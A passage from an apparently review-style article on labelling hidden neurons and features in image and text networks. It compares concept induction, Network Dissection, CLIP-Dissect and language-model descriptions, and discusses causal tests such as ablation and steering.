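Other work supports the general pattern. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in four vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures were most common in early and middle layers, while objects, plants and animals dominated later layers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a similar shift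 from textures to higher-level concepts in a ResNet50v2.

Dalal and colleagues suggest that the rate falls because deeper layers become more selective and more focused on the task. A simpler explanation is that the vocabulary doesn't suit deep neurons. If these neurons respond to leaves or flowers, measurements of texture and brightness will describe them badly, even when their meaning is clear. A low rate in the deep layers therefore doesn't show that those neurons are hard to interpret.

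The high rate for edges in the middle layers also needs a baseline. Convolutional filters compare neighbouring pixels, so some of their outputs would probably rise with edge strength even in an untrained network. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights would show how much of the 64.5 percent comes from training, but Dalal and colleagues don't report doing this.

A high share of texture labels also does not mean that a network depends mainly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) smoothed away the texture in photographs, and a standard ResNet50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy. The network kept only 28 percent when they instead disrupted local shape by cutting the photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces.

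### Validation and reliance on the background

Dalal and colleagues found no relationship between the validation rate and how well the networks could classify patches, though they had expected there might be one. The last column below shows validated labels as a share of all 21,000 cases for each collection, instead of only the tested ones.

| Collection | Patch accuracy above chance (points) | Validated, of tested | Validated, of all cases |
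|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop (crops and weeds) | 41.1 | 29.0% | 7.8% |
| OpenSprayer (weeds) | 20.2 | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| Cassava (leaf diseases) | 13.6 | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| Sugarcane (leaf diseases) | 7.8 | 40.5% | 19.3% |
| Oxford 102 (flower species) | 0.7 | 28.0% | 14.8% |

WeedCrop has the second-highest validation rate when only tested labels are counted but the lowest when all cases are counted, because more than half of its readable labels matched too few or too many held-out patches to be tested. When all cases are counted, the three collections with the highest patch accuracy have the three lowest validation rates, but five collections are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

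Patch accuracy is also an unreliable measure of reliance on the background. In the September study, Dalal and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of images from each class. On WeedCrop patches, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 then scored almost exactly 50 percent, with an average precision near 25 percent, as a network would if it gave the same answer every time. If that is what happened, the original score of about 90 percent only reflects how common one class is. On Cassava, two of the four networks fell to about chance or below. Of the three "high bias" collections, only OpenSprayer stayed above chance with all four networks, so the description is well supported only for OpenSprayer.

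Dalal and colleagues call the validated labels "context-sensitive" because the patches are mostly background. But a neuron that responds to sharp edges in soil may respond just as strongly to sharp edges in a leaf. The centre patches sometimes show the plant, so they allow the closest comparison, but their results are inconsistent. WeedCrop had its highest validation rate there (43.1 percent) and Oxford 102 its lowest (18.7 percent). Averaged over the collections and depths, rates at the five positions ranged only from 24.1 to 29.5 percent.

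The patches are also unlike the networks' training images. Enlarging a patch from 20 pixels to 224 or 299 produces a blurred image with no fine detail. A neuron that responds to this image may respond differently when the same soil fills the corner of an ordinary photograph.

### Labels without annotators

With measured properties, nobody has to outline objects, match tags to Wikipedia categories or search the web for test images, which is the most laborious part of concept induction. The method also works on any collection of photographs. Anyone with the images and the software can recalculate the measurements, so the labels do not depend on what an annotator noticed or which synonym ranked first.

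However, the labels are hard to read. "Cross_walk" may be wrong, but people know what it means and can look for counterexamples. Few people can picture a Gabor value between 0.105 and 0.150, and a Chebyshev–Fourier coefficient has no everyday name. The intervals for the same measurement can also differ between collections and patch positions. Tamura texture is easier to put into words, since "coarse" and "high contrast" describe something visible. Showing a few matching and non-matching patches beside each label would make the others easier to understand.

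Researchers could also correlate each measurement directly with a neuron's activation, without using intervals. This would be faster, use all the patches and keep the order of the values. Concept induction can add labels that combine several measurements or cover only a middle range. Dalal and colleagues do not compare the two approaches or report how many of their 13,164 validated labels are of either kind.

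## Whether the network uses the concept a neuron is labelled with

Dalal and colleagues write in the conclusion of the agricultural study that their associations "alone do not establish which features causally influence classification decisions". The same is true of the object labels in the scene networks, but it is easier to overlook there because a name like "cross_walk" sounds like part of an explanation of how the network recognises a street.

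### Three senses of "faithful"

A label can be faithful to a neuron in three senses:

- **Fit:** the label separates the images that researchers used to find it.
- **Prediction:** the label indicates which new images will activate the neuron.
- **Use:** the network relies on the labelled concept when it makes a decision.

Coverage measures how well a label fits a neuron, and the confirmation step and the Mann-Whitney test measure how well the label predicts the neuron's activation, at least for images from a web search. None of the neuron studies tests whether the network uses the labelled concept. But the 2026 article by Dalal and colleagues phrases each hypothesis in causal terms, as "Concept X drives Neuron N", and its list of limitations and future work does not include a causal test.

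For a network to use a concept through a neuron, the concept's presence in an image has to raise the neuron's activation, and that activation has to change the network's answer. A neuron labelled "crosswalk" could respond to crosswalks but have almost no influence on the score for any category. It could also strongly influence the score for "street" while responding to asphalt rather than crosswalks.

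The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) divides neuron-level explanations into methods that measure how similar a concept is to a neuron's activations and methods that look for a causal relationship between them. It puts Network Dissection in the first group, and concept induction belongs there too.

### Rival labels that pass the same test

Several neurons have two or three different labels that all pass the Mann-Whitney test. The table shows five of these neurons. The article prints CLIP-Dissect's z-scores with the opposite sign, so the table reverses their signs to match the others.

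| Neuron | Label | Method | z | Median activation, target / non-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | shower_stall, cistern | concept induction | −8.30 | 5.34 / 0.32 |
| 8 | Bathroom | GPT-4 | −9.57 | 4.10 / 0.00 |
| 1 | cross_walk | concept induction | −8.92 | 4.13 / 0.00 |
| 1 | Street Scene | GPT-4 | −9.62 | 4.20 / 0.00 |
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table | concept induction | −7.15 | 2.12 / 0.00 |
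| 41 | Living Room | GPT-4 | −9.31 | 2.30 / 0.00 |
| 18 | slope | concept induction | −2.03 | 1.44 / 1.00 |
| 18 | Outdoor Scenery | GPT-4 | −3.96 | 2.20 / 1.20 |
| 18 | dining | CLIP-Dissect | −4.52 | 3.11 / 1.44 |
| 38 | Living Room | GPT-4 | −5.53 | 2.20 / 0.30 |
| 38 | bathroom | CLIP-Dissect | −7.14 | 1.83 / 0.00 |

The z-scores don't show which label is better, because they depend on the number of images and on the non-target pool, which differed between methods. For neuron 8, both z-scores mean that the target image activated the neuron more than the non-target image in roughly nine out of ten pairs. GPT-4's score is further from zero mainly because its test used more images.

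The medians are easier to compare because both sets of images went through the same neuron. For neuron 8, the median activation was higher for images found with "shower_stall, cistern" than for images found with "Bathroom" (5.34 against 4.10). This is weak evidence that bathroom fixtures help activate the neuron, but the samples contain only 35 and 41 images, and the "Bathroom" search may have returned images showing fewer fixtures. The medians for neuron 1 are almost equal.

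Neurons 18 and 38 are harder to explain because their labels describe different places. Neuron 18 is labelled both dining room and outdoor scenery, and neuron 38 is labelled both bathroom and living room. Neuron 38 may respond to furnished rooms in general, in which case both of its labels are too narrow. CLIP-Dissect's run may contain an error, so its two labels are less certain than the others. But incompatible labels can pass the test anyway, because a label only has to beat the average of whatever other images are in the pool.

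The test cannot show whether neuron 8 responds to cisterns or to bathrooms in general, because cisterns appear almost only in bathrooms. The same problem arises with crosswalks and streets. White tiles, towels and mirrors would also pass the test as labels for neuron 8, for the same reason. Ten thousand more images from the same searches would lower the p-value without removing the ambiguity.

There is also reason to suspect that a neuron labelled with an object is responding to the scene instead. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared how easily a simple classifier can learn objects and scenes from the features of a ResNet18 network. One explanation of the class "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. If toilets are harder to learn from a network's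 features than bathrooms are, the network probably does not recognise bathrooms by detecting toilets first. The classifiers that Dalal and colleagues trained to obtain concept activation vectors could be used to make the same comparison in their network.

### Images that would separate the labels

To tell the labels apart, researchers need images in which the object and the scene do not occur together. The table gives the activation that three hypotheses about neuron 8 predict for such images. It simplifies the label to "cistern".

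| Image | Detects cisterns | Detects bathrooms | Detects white ceramic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom with a cistern | high | high | high |
| Bathroom without a cistern | low | high | high |
| Cisterns in a plumber's warehouse | high | low | high |
| Bathroom with its cistern edited out | low | high | slightly lower |
| Living room with a cistern edited in | high | low | slightly higher |
| Living room without a cistern | low | low | low |

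The published tests rely mostly on images like those in the first and last rows, where all three hypotheses make the same prediction. Dalal and colleagues could test the second row without new images, because ADE20K records both the scene and its objects. They could compare neuron 8's activations for bathrooms with and without a cistern tag, after checking the untagged images for cisterns that the annotators missed.

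Edited images give stronger evidence because everything else in the photograph stays the same. The editing itself can affect a neuron, though, for example by leaving a blurred patch. Researchers should therefore also remove an unrelated object of similar size, such as a towel, and check that the activation falls less. The full label, "shower_stall, cistern", joins two objects with "and", so removing either one should lower the activation. If only the shower stall matters, the "cistern" part of the label is wrong.

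*TCNL* (2022) used a similar test on a classifier of mammals. It removed the head from each image and measured how far each neuron's activation fell. Neurons whose activation fell more than average counted as related to the concept "head". That threshold is too low, because some neurons will exceed the average in almost any network, even if none of them detects heads. Comparing the fall with the effect of removing another part of the animal would fix this.

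### Switching neurons off and on

Editing an image tests the link from concept to activation. To test the link from activation to answer, researchers change the activation directly and leave the image alone. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of such methods, calls the resulting change the neuron's indirect effect:

indirect effect = m(x, with z set to z₂) − m(x, with z at its natural value z₁)

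Here x is the input, z is the neuron's activation and m is some measure of the output, such as the score for "bathroom".

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is called ablation, and raising or lowering it is called steering. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour across a range of inputs, while steering suggests whether it is sufficient in a given context. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, does both by multiplying an activation by a number α. Zero removes the activation, values between 0 and 1 weaken it, and values above 1 amplify it. Multiplication can't switch on an inactive unit, and many neurons in the scene network output exactly zero for much of the test set. Switching them on requires adding to the activation.

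Ablation would be unusually easy in that network. The 64 neurons feed directly into the output layer, so the score for each category is a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant. Switching off neuron 8 lowers the score by its weight times its activation. If its weight for "bathroom" were 0.5, ablating it at its median activation of 5.34 for its target images would lower the bathroom score by 2.67. The odds of "bathroom" against a category for which neuron 8 has a weight of zero would then fall by a factor of e^2.67, or about 14. Dalal and colleagues already have the weights and the activations for 1,370 images, so they could calculate the effect of every neuron on every category without running the network again, but their articles do not report this.

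The same weights would show whether the effect is specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) defines ablation specificity as the change in the intended target divided by the average change in everything else. A value near 1 means the intervention causes only general damage. In this layer, each change equals a weight times the same activation, which cancels out of the ratio. Neuron 8's specificity for "bathroom" would therefore be the size of its weight to that category divided by the average size of its weights to the other nine.

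A large effect would still not show that the network uses cisterns, because a neuron that detects whole bathrooms would have the same effect. Testing this requires combining the two kinds of experiment. Suppose neuron 8 has an activation of 5.0 for a photograph of a bathroom, and its weight for the bathroom score is 0.5. If editing out the cistern reduces the activation to 4.8, the score falls by only 0.1 through this neuron. If the activation drops to 0.5, the score falls by 2.25. The neuron contributes to the decision in both cases, but the cistern contributes much only in the second.

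*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies this kind of combined test to language models. In one task, the model has to complete the prompt "The year after Y is" with the next year. The researchers take a neuron's activation from a run with one year and insert it into a run with another. If the neuron carries the information about years, as its explanation implies, the model's answer should change accordingly. The equivalent test for neuron 8 would insert its activation from the edited bathroom into a run on the original photograph.

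### What interventions have shown in vision networks

Early results suggested that interpretable neurons might not matter much. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which removing units that respond selectively to one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that changing a single neuron barely affected the probability of the correct class, while changing a learned combination of neurons raised it by about 20 percent.

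Removing a unit can greatly affect accuracy on one class but barely change overall accuracy, so *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* measures accuracy separately for each of 365 scene classes. The researchers removed units from the 512-unit last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network by setting their outputs to zero. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, then measured the reduction on held-out images. The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

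| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent, averaged over all 365 classes. This is good evidence that a few units carry most of the information about each scene. The units' labels make sense for ski resorts, even though the researchers did not use the labels to choose the units. But the researchers did not edit the snow out of the photographs, so the experiment does not show whether the "snow" unit responds to snow or to any large white area.

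The same study also switched units on and off in a network that generates images, where researchers can see the effect in the output. Switching off 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels from generated pictures of churches and left other objects intact. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors where a building could have one, but not in the sky. With a classifier, researchers have to infer a unit's role from changes in the scores.

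Researchers can also build a network so that it has to use its labelled neurons. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the final layer receives only neurons that training has matched to named concepts. One such network mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat. Changing the activation of the "a hat" neuron from 2.70 to zero corrected the answer. The link from neuron to answer is part of the design, but researchers still need to test whether the neuron responds only to hats, and in this case it evidently also responded to a strainer.

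Much of the recent work studies features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) tests both causal links for such features. The researchers edited road scenes in ways that should make a car stop, and recorded which features changed. They then raised those features without editing the scene, and measured the change in braking. Features that responded to the edits also tended to produce the expected braking. The comparison covers only the most responsive features for each edit, so it doesn't show how common this agreement is among all features.

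Steering is less reliable in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026). There, steering moved the monitored feature in the intended direction, up or down, 64.4 percent of the time for features of individual image patches and 87.0 percent for features of the whole image. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

Interventions can understate or overstate a neuron's role. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language models, warns that ablating one feature understates its role if other features carry the same information. This is probably true of the scene network, since four neurons have labels that mention skyscrapers and at least five respond to bathrooms. Dalal and colleagues would have to ablate those neurons together as well as individually. Steering can cause the opposite error, because it may put the network in a state that no real input produces.

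Showing that a network uses a neuron requires an intervention, because a neuron's activation can correlate with the network's output without affecting it. In the agricultural study, Dalal and colleagues chose neurons whose activations correlated with the network's confidence and described them as "decision-relevant". *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) used a comparable rule on a language model, picking 300 features partly by their correlation with correct answers. Ablating them one at a time changed the model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. The agricultural neurons may have larger effects, but the correlations alone don't establish this.

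### Checks on the labelling procedure

Some checks test the labelling method instead of a particular label. The simplest is to run the method where there is nothing to find, such as on a network with random weights or on activations shuffled among the images. High coverage in either case would show that the original scores mean little. The 2026 article reports neither control.

Another check uses units whose meaning is already known. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses such units, including output neurons, to compare ways of scoring a label. Correlation between the label and the activations most reliably ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. The scene network has ten output neurons of known meaning, including one that scores "bathroom". Since the ontology leaves out scene names, concept induction could only describe that neuron by objects. If concept induction labelled it "shower_stall,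 cistern", the same label on neuron 8 would not be evidence against neuron 8 being a bathroom detector.

The same framework includes the test that deletes half of a concept's labels, which exposed the weakness of Cliff's delta. A second test adds wrong concept labels to make a correct label too broad. A scoring method passes if, in every test, its score falls noticeably for more than 90 percent of units. The table matches the results to the measures used for concept induction. The target activation rate corresponds to precision in the framework, although Dalal and colleagues call it recall.

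| Measure in the neuron studies | Name in the framework | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when labels are added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails both |
| Target activation rate | precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails the first |
| Mann-Whitney U | inverse AUC (closest match) | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails the first |
| not used for confirmation | F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
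| not used for confirmation | correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

All three measures used to find or test the labels are therefore poor at detecting a label that is too narrow. The framework gives the example of a neuron that responds to all pets. The label "dog" gets a perfect target rate because every dog activates the neuron, even though cats do too. If neuron 8 detects bathrooms, "shower_stall, cistern" would also get a high target rate despite being too narrow, and its measured rate was 100 percent. Correlation or F1 on a fully annotated set of images would penalise the label for every bathroom that activates the neuron but lacks those objects.

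A label can also depend on the images used to find it. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, first with ADE20K and then with Pascal, another annotated collection. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. This may be partly because objects occur at different rates in the two collections. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of those from ADE20K.

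The replications of concept induction do not test whether a neuron keeps its label when the images change, because they changed the network too. A direct test would label the original network's neurons again with SUN2012 photographs. Labels that stayed the same would be more credible. But cisterns are found in bathrooms in both collections, so even a stable label could name the wrong thing.

Research on language models has the same gap. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list ten studies that score a description by how well another model can use it to predict activations, but only three that intervene on the unit. They find a growing demand for causal evaluation.

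### What a correlational label is good for

A label that only predicts activation can still help researchers find bias. Dalal and colleagues recall networks that could identify which hospital had produced a chest X-ray. Because pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals, this information affected the diagnoses. If a neuron in such a network were labelled "metal marker", researchers would have reason to cover the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes. The label would be useful even if the neuron turned out to respond to something else that differs between the hospitals.

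Labels also make causal experiments practical. Editing thousands of kinds of object out of photographs to test each neuron would take far too long, but testing the three highest-ranked labels for each of 50 neurons would take at most 150 sets of edits, and a wrong label would waste only one set. Concept induction suits this because it returns a ranked list and names objects, which are easier to remove from a picture than a scene is.

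More work is wasted if someone acts on the label without running the experiment. Suppose a network mistakes hospital washrooms for home bathrooms, and its developers attribute the error to a neuron labelled "cistern". They could collect hundreds of new photographs with and without cisterns and retrain the network, but the error would remain if the neuron had been responding to the tiles.

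## Text models and large language models

In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) applied the neuron procedure to news articles instead of photographs. They kept the rule for sorting examples and the two-stage test, but replaced the search for a class expression with a much simpler method.

### Labelling neurons in a news classifier

The articles come from AG News, a collection of 127,600 short news items in four categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech). Das and colleagues trained three networks on 120,000 of them and chose the most accurate, an LSTM, which classified 90 percent of the other 7,600 correctly. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and retains information from earlier words. Like the scene network, it has a layer of 64 neurons just before the output. For each neuron, the group sorted the 7,600 test items using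 the usual cut-offs of 80 and 20 percent of the neuron's maximum activation.

News items have no object tags, so the group built the labels from the words in them:

1. Find the words with the highest TF-IDF weights in the positive items. This weight is high for a word that occurs often in a text but in few texts overall, so "Baghdad" scores high and "the" scores low.
2. Remove words that are also common in the negative items.
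3. Look up the remaining words in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links each meaning to broader ones, and take each word's most common meaning as a noun.

This is not strictly concept induction, because it uses neither a reasoner nor ECII, and its labels are lists of up to three concepts with no "and" or "or" between them.

WordNet's hierarchy seems to have shaped the labels, whereas the Wikipedia hierarchy had no visible effect on those for the scene network. Several labels pair a word with its parent in WordNet, such as "league" with "association" and "software" with "code". The paper does not describe this step, which can go wrong. WordNet's most common meaning of "oil" is a greasy liquid, whose parent is the biochemistry term "lipid". Two neurons that probably responded to news about oil prices therefore have the label "oil, lipid, monetary_value".

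GPT-4 wrote test sentences for 53 neurons; the other 11 never activated or had no usable nouns. For each of the 53, it wrote 20 target sentences, which contain the label's concepts, and 20 non-target sentences, which do not. Each stage used half of these sentences, so every test compares ten target sentences with ten non-target ones. In the first stage, 31 neurons responded to at least 80 percent of their target sentences (the paper's full table lists 32). Of these, 25 did so again in the second stage, and 23 also passed the Mann-Whitney test.

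The 23 successful labels closely follow the network's four output categories:

| Most likely category | Typical label | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sci/Tech | software, code, internet | 8 |
| World | iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad | 7 |
| Sports | time_period, activity, league | 7 |
| Business | company, institution | 1 |

All seven World neurons have the same three concepts, presumably because Iraq and Gaza dominated the news when the articles appeared, around 2004. As with the "snowy_mountain" neurons, these labels add little to the output names. The test was also easy to pass, because a sentence that mentions Iraq, Gaza and Baghdad is almost certain to be about conflict or politics. Testing the neurons on a football report from Baghdad, or on a report about a war somewhere else, would help show whether they respond to the places or to the subject.

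The published statistics also contradict each other. With ten sentences on each side, the most extreme possible z-score is −50/√175, or −3.78, which occurs only when every target sentence activates the neuron more than every non-target sentence. Twenty of the 25 neurons have exactly this score. But for 15 of them, the same table reports that only 80 or 90 percent of the target sentences activated the neuron, while at least 10 percent of the non-target sentences did. With that z-score, if any non-target sentence exceeds the activation threshold, every target sentence must exceed it too. The percentages and the z-scores must come from different data or different calculations, or one of them is wrong.

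Das and colleagues conclude that the concepts influence the network's output, but they did not intervene on the neurons to check. Their study shows that the sorting rule and the test work on text with little change. It provides less evidence about ontologies, because the method relied mostly on word counts.

### From 64 neurons to a transformer

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have applied concept induction to the neurons of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models and many newer image models. Dalal and colleagues reviewed earlier uses of the method that November and listed only image networks. The most similar method for transformers is NeSyViT, which extracts logical rules from vision transformers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that NeSyViT adds a new layer to the network and trains that layer's neurons to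 be mostly inactive and to output values close to 0 or 1. It then labels these neurons by their overlap with annotated image regions, as Network Dissection does. Concept induction instead labels a network's existing neurons without changing the network.

In a transformer, the positive examples would also have to be tokens in their context instead of whole articles. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) defines a neuron as a unit that outputs one number at each position in the input. An article of 500 tokens therefore gives 500 activations per neuron. There are far more neurons as well, with 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards.

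### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. In this invented example, two neurons represent three topics:

| Topic of the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| law | 1.0 | 0 |
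| cooking | 0 | 1.0 |
| football | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Later layers can distinguish the topics by using both neurons' activations together, as long as the topics rarely occur in the same text. An article about both law and cooking would activate both neurons fully and look like one about football.

Concept induction would give neuron A a misleading label. Texts about law activate the neuron at its maximum and become the positive examples, texts about cooking become the negative examples, and texts about football fall between the two cut-offs and are excluded. The label "law" would fit the examples perfectly, even though the neuron also responds to every text about football. Labelling groups of neurons would address this, but as Dalal and colleagues noted in 2023, there are far too many groups to test them all.

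Most current work on language models uses sparse autoencoders instead, which learn one direction per feature and rebuild each set of activations from as few features as possible. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective, which the autoencoder minimises on average:

loss = ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ Ω(z)

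Here h is the list of activations, z is the list of feature values, D holds the directions and b is a constant offset. The first term measures the error in rebuilding h. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of features.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three topics above as directions, b is zero and the penalty is the sum of the feature values. It can rebuild the activations (0.7, 0.7) exactly with either the football feature at 1.0 or the law and cooking features at 0.7 each. The weighted penalty is 1.0 × λ for the first and 1.4 × λ for the second, so minimising the objective selects football, which is correct. The autoencoder now represents neuron A's two meanings with separate features.

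Concept induction needs only one number per example, so it could label these features without any change to the search. However, Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that one concept may be split across several features, or a specialised feature may take over part of a broader one. For instance, a feature for cities might stay inactive at "Baghdad" because a separate Baghdad feature already carries that information. The label "city" would then misclassify every mention of Baghdad. A description logic can express the exact label, "city, but not Baghdad". The published neuron labels never use "not", but this would be a good reason to allow it.

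### Tags for ambiguous words, grammar and intent

Each word in a text has to be tagged with its meaning in context. A program could match words to an ontology by spelling, but that isn't enough because "oil" can mean crude oil, cooking oil or oil paint. ADE20K's annotators settled such questions when they named the objects in its images. For text, someone would have to do this for each token, and the ontology would need a separate class for each meaning.

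Many features also respond to things that a hierarchy of objects does not include. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features from two small language models that experts had described by hand. The 15 most common descriptions all concern grammar or pronouns, such as "plural nouns", "singular subjects" and "she", and cover 326 features, or 45 percent. A random sample would probably contain fewer such features, because the descriptions suggest that the original study focused on subject-verb agreement.

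Grammar may be one of the easier gaps to fill, because its categories form a hierarchy and software can tag parts of speech automatically. For example, plural animate nouns are a subclass of plural nouns, which are a subclass of nouns. An ontology could describe a feature for plural animate nouns as Noun ⊓ Animate ⊓ ∃hasNumber.Plural. This description would make more use of a class hierarchy and of relations than the photograph labels do.

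Of those 326 features, 66 have descriptions such as "promotes plural verbs", which concern the model's next word rather than its input. Concept induction describes the inputs that activate a unit, so it would miss these effects unless the ontology also recorded which word the model tends to produce next.

Intent is harder to tag, because it may not belong to any particular word. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who fails for the fourth time to take a selfie on the Golden Gate Bridge and comments, "Well, that went well." No single token is sarcastic, so the tag would have to apply to the whole passage. People would also disagree about such tags more often than about whether a photograph contains a car. The same is true of steps in an argument, which have no standard list of categories comparable to parts of speech.

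### Finding test sentences

A web search for "cross_walk" mostly returns pictures of crosswalks, but a search for "plural nouns" returns pages about grammar, and a search for "sarcasm" returns definitions and discussions of it. Researchers therefore have to write test sentences or take them from a large body of text, and *Calibrated concept profiles* points to a weakness of each method. For example, code written from a template to test for the concept of a for loop uses the loop in the same role every time, so the result may not hold for other code. Code sampled from a corpus contains loops in many roles, but researchers have no control over them.

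Sentences written by a language model, as in the AG News study, are quick to produce and can cover any concept, but they may share a style that differs from the network's usual input. For a fair comparison, the non-target sentences should come from the same source and resemble the target sentences in everything except the concept.

Text is easier to edit cleanly than images. Removing a cistern from a photograph takes careful editing and can leave traces, but replacing "Baghdad" with "Oslo" is quick and leaves a normal sentence. Researchers could make thousands of pairs of sentences like this and measure how much each change affects a feature.

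### Computing time and annotation

The agricultural study by Dalal and colleagues is the largest published use of concept induction on hidden neurons. Its 105,000 runs were limited to 60 seconds each, so they took at most 1,750 hours, or 73 days, on one processor. At the same limit, labelling a million features with one run each would take at most about 16,700 hours. The runs are independent, so 1,000 processors could finish them in about 17 hours. McCann estimates that a model has between 100,000 and 10 million features, and 10 million would take the same 1,000 processors about a week.

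Those figures are optimistic in some ways. Each agricultural run covered one family of measurements, and the study tested an average of seven families per neuron. Seven runs for each of a million features would take up to 117,000 hours. A larger ontology would also slow the search. More than a quarter of the agricultural runs returned no expression. But the search is getting faster. Demir (2025) describes tDL, a learner based on decision trees that never makes more queries than it has examples. On DBpedia, which has 1.1 billion statements, tDL learned accurate expressions, while the competing systems returned nothing.

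Annotation by hand would be a much tighter limit than computing time. The scene studies used the same 1,370 tagged images for every neuron, but a sparse feature may activate only once in many thousands of tokens, so a small shared set would leave most features without positive examples. If each of a million features needed 50 tagged snippets of text, with snippets from other features serving as negatives, workers would have to tag 50 million snippets. The workers who completed the ADE20K annotations took about 80 seconds per image. At the same pace and rate of pay, with only one worker per snippet, the tagging would take 1.1 million hours, about 67 times the computing time for single runs, and cost more than $8 million. Those workers only ticked boxes on a checklist, which is much easier than tagging text with an open vocabulary.

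### How language-model features get their names

Most researchers skip the tags and the ontology and have a language model describe each feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical recent procedure. The researchers group documents by how strongly they activate a feature, take a short snippet around the strongest token in each sampled document, and highlight the tokens that activate the feature. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads ten of these documents and writes a description of at most 20 words. The model then tests the description by predicting which activation group each of 50 documents belongs to, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual groups.

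A language model can name grammar and intent as easily as objects because it describes neurons in ordinary language. The main difficulty is accuracy. When OpenAI researchers introduced the approach in 2023, GPT-4 described all the neurons in GPT-2 XL, then used those descriptions in a separate run to predict the neurons' activations. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (0.3 percent) scored at least 0.8 for how well the predictions matched the actual activations. Many of the low scores are probably due to neurons with several meanings, which no short description fits.

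People can sometimes use recent descriptions to predict what activates a feature. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of sparse features in a medical search model, five medical experts judged from a feature's description whether a given passage would activate it. Their average ratings were correct for 27 of 30 passages. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result reflects the best descriptions rather than typical ones. Filters similarly limit what a result covers. The filter in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) rejects features that mix unrelated meanings, and any accuracy measured after such a filter does not apply to the rejected features.

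The automatic scores are also hard to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test called fuzzing, in which a language model is given snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In stored results for 500 GPT-2 features, the language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that only counted the marked tokens, without using the description, reached 0.969, because the software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in snippets that did not activate the feature and 1.9 in snippets that did. This rule requires knowing how many tokens the software marks in the non-activating snippets. A version without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

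Chen found no sign that the language models were exploiting the count, so their scores may be genuine. But a score of 0.838 does not show that a description is good if a rule that ignores the description can score higher. In a cleaner test on 49 features, with the text cut at random points, predictions based on the real descriptions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations, compared with 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but far too little to predict a feature's behaviour closely.

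Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, sparse autoencoders scored about as well when fitted to language models with random weights as when fitted to trained ones. A description can evidently fit well without revealing anything the model learned. The scene studies do not report a random-weight control, so concept induction could have the same weakness.

Even an accurate description may fit many features. Of McCann's 722 features, 82 percent share their description with at least one other, and 101 are called "plural nouns". The experts' notes show that these are not all duplicates, since some respond mainly in algebra and others in scientific writing. To measure the problem, McCann proposes collecting texts that activate one feature but not a similar one, and texts that do the opposite, then checking whether the description distinguishes the two sets.

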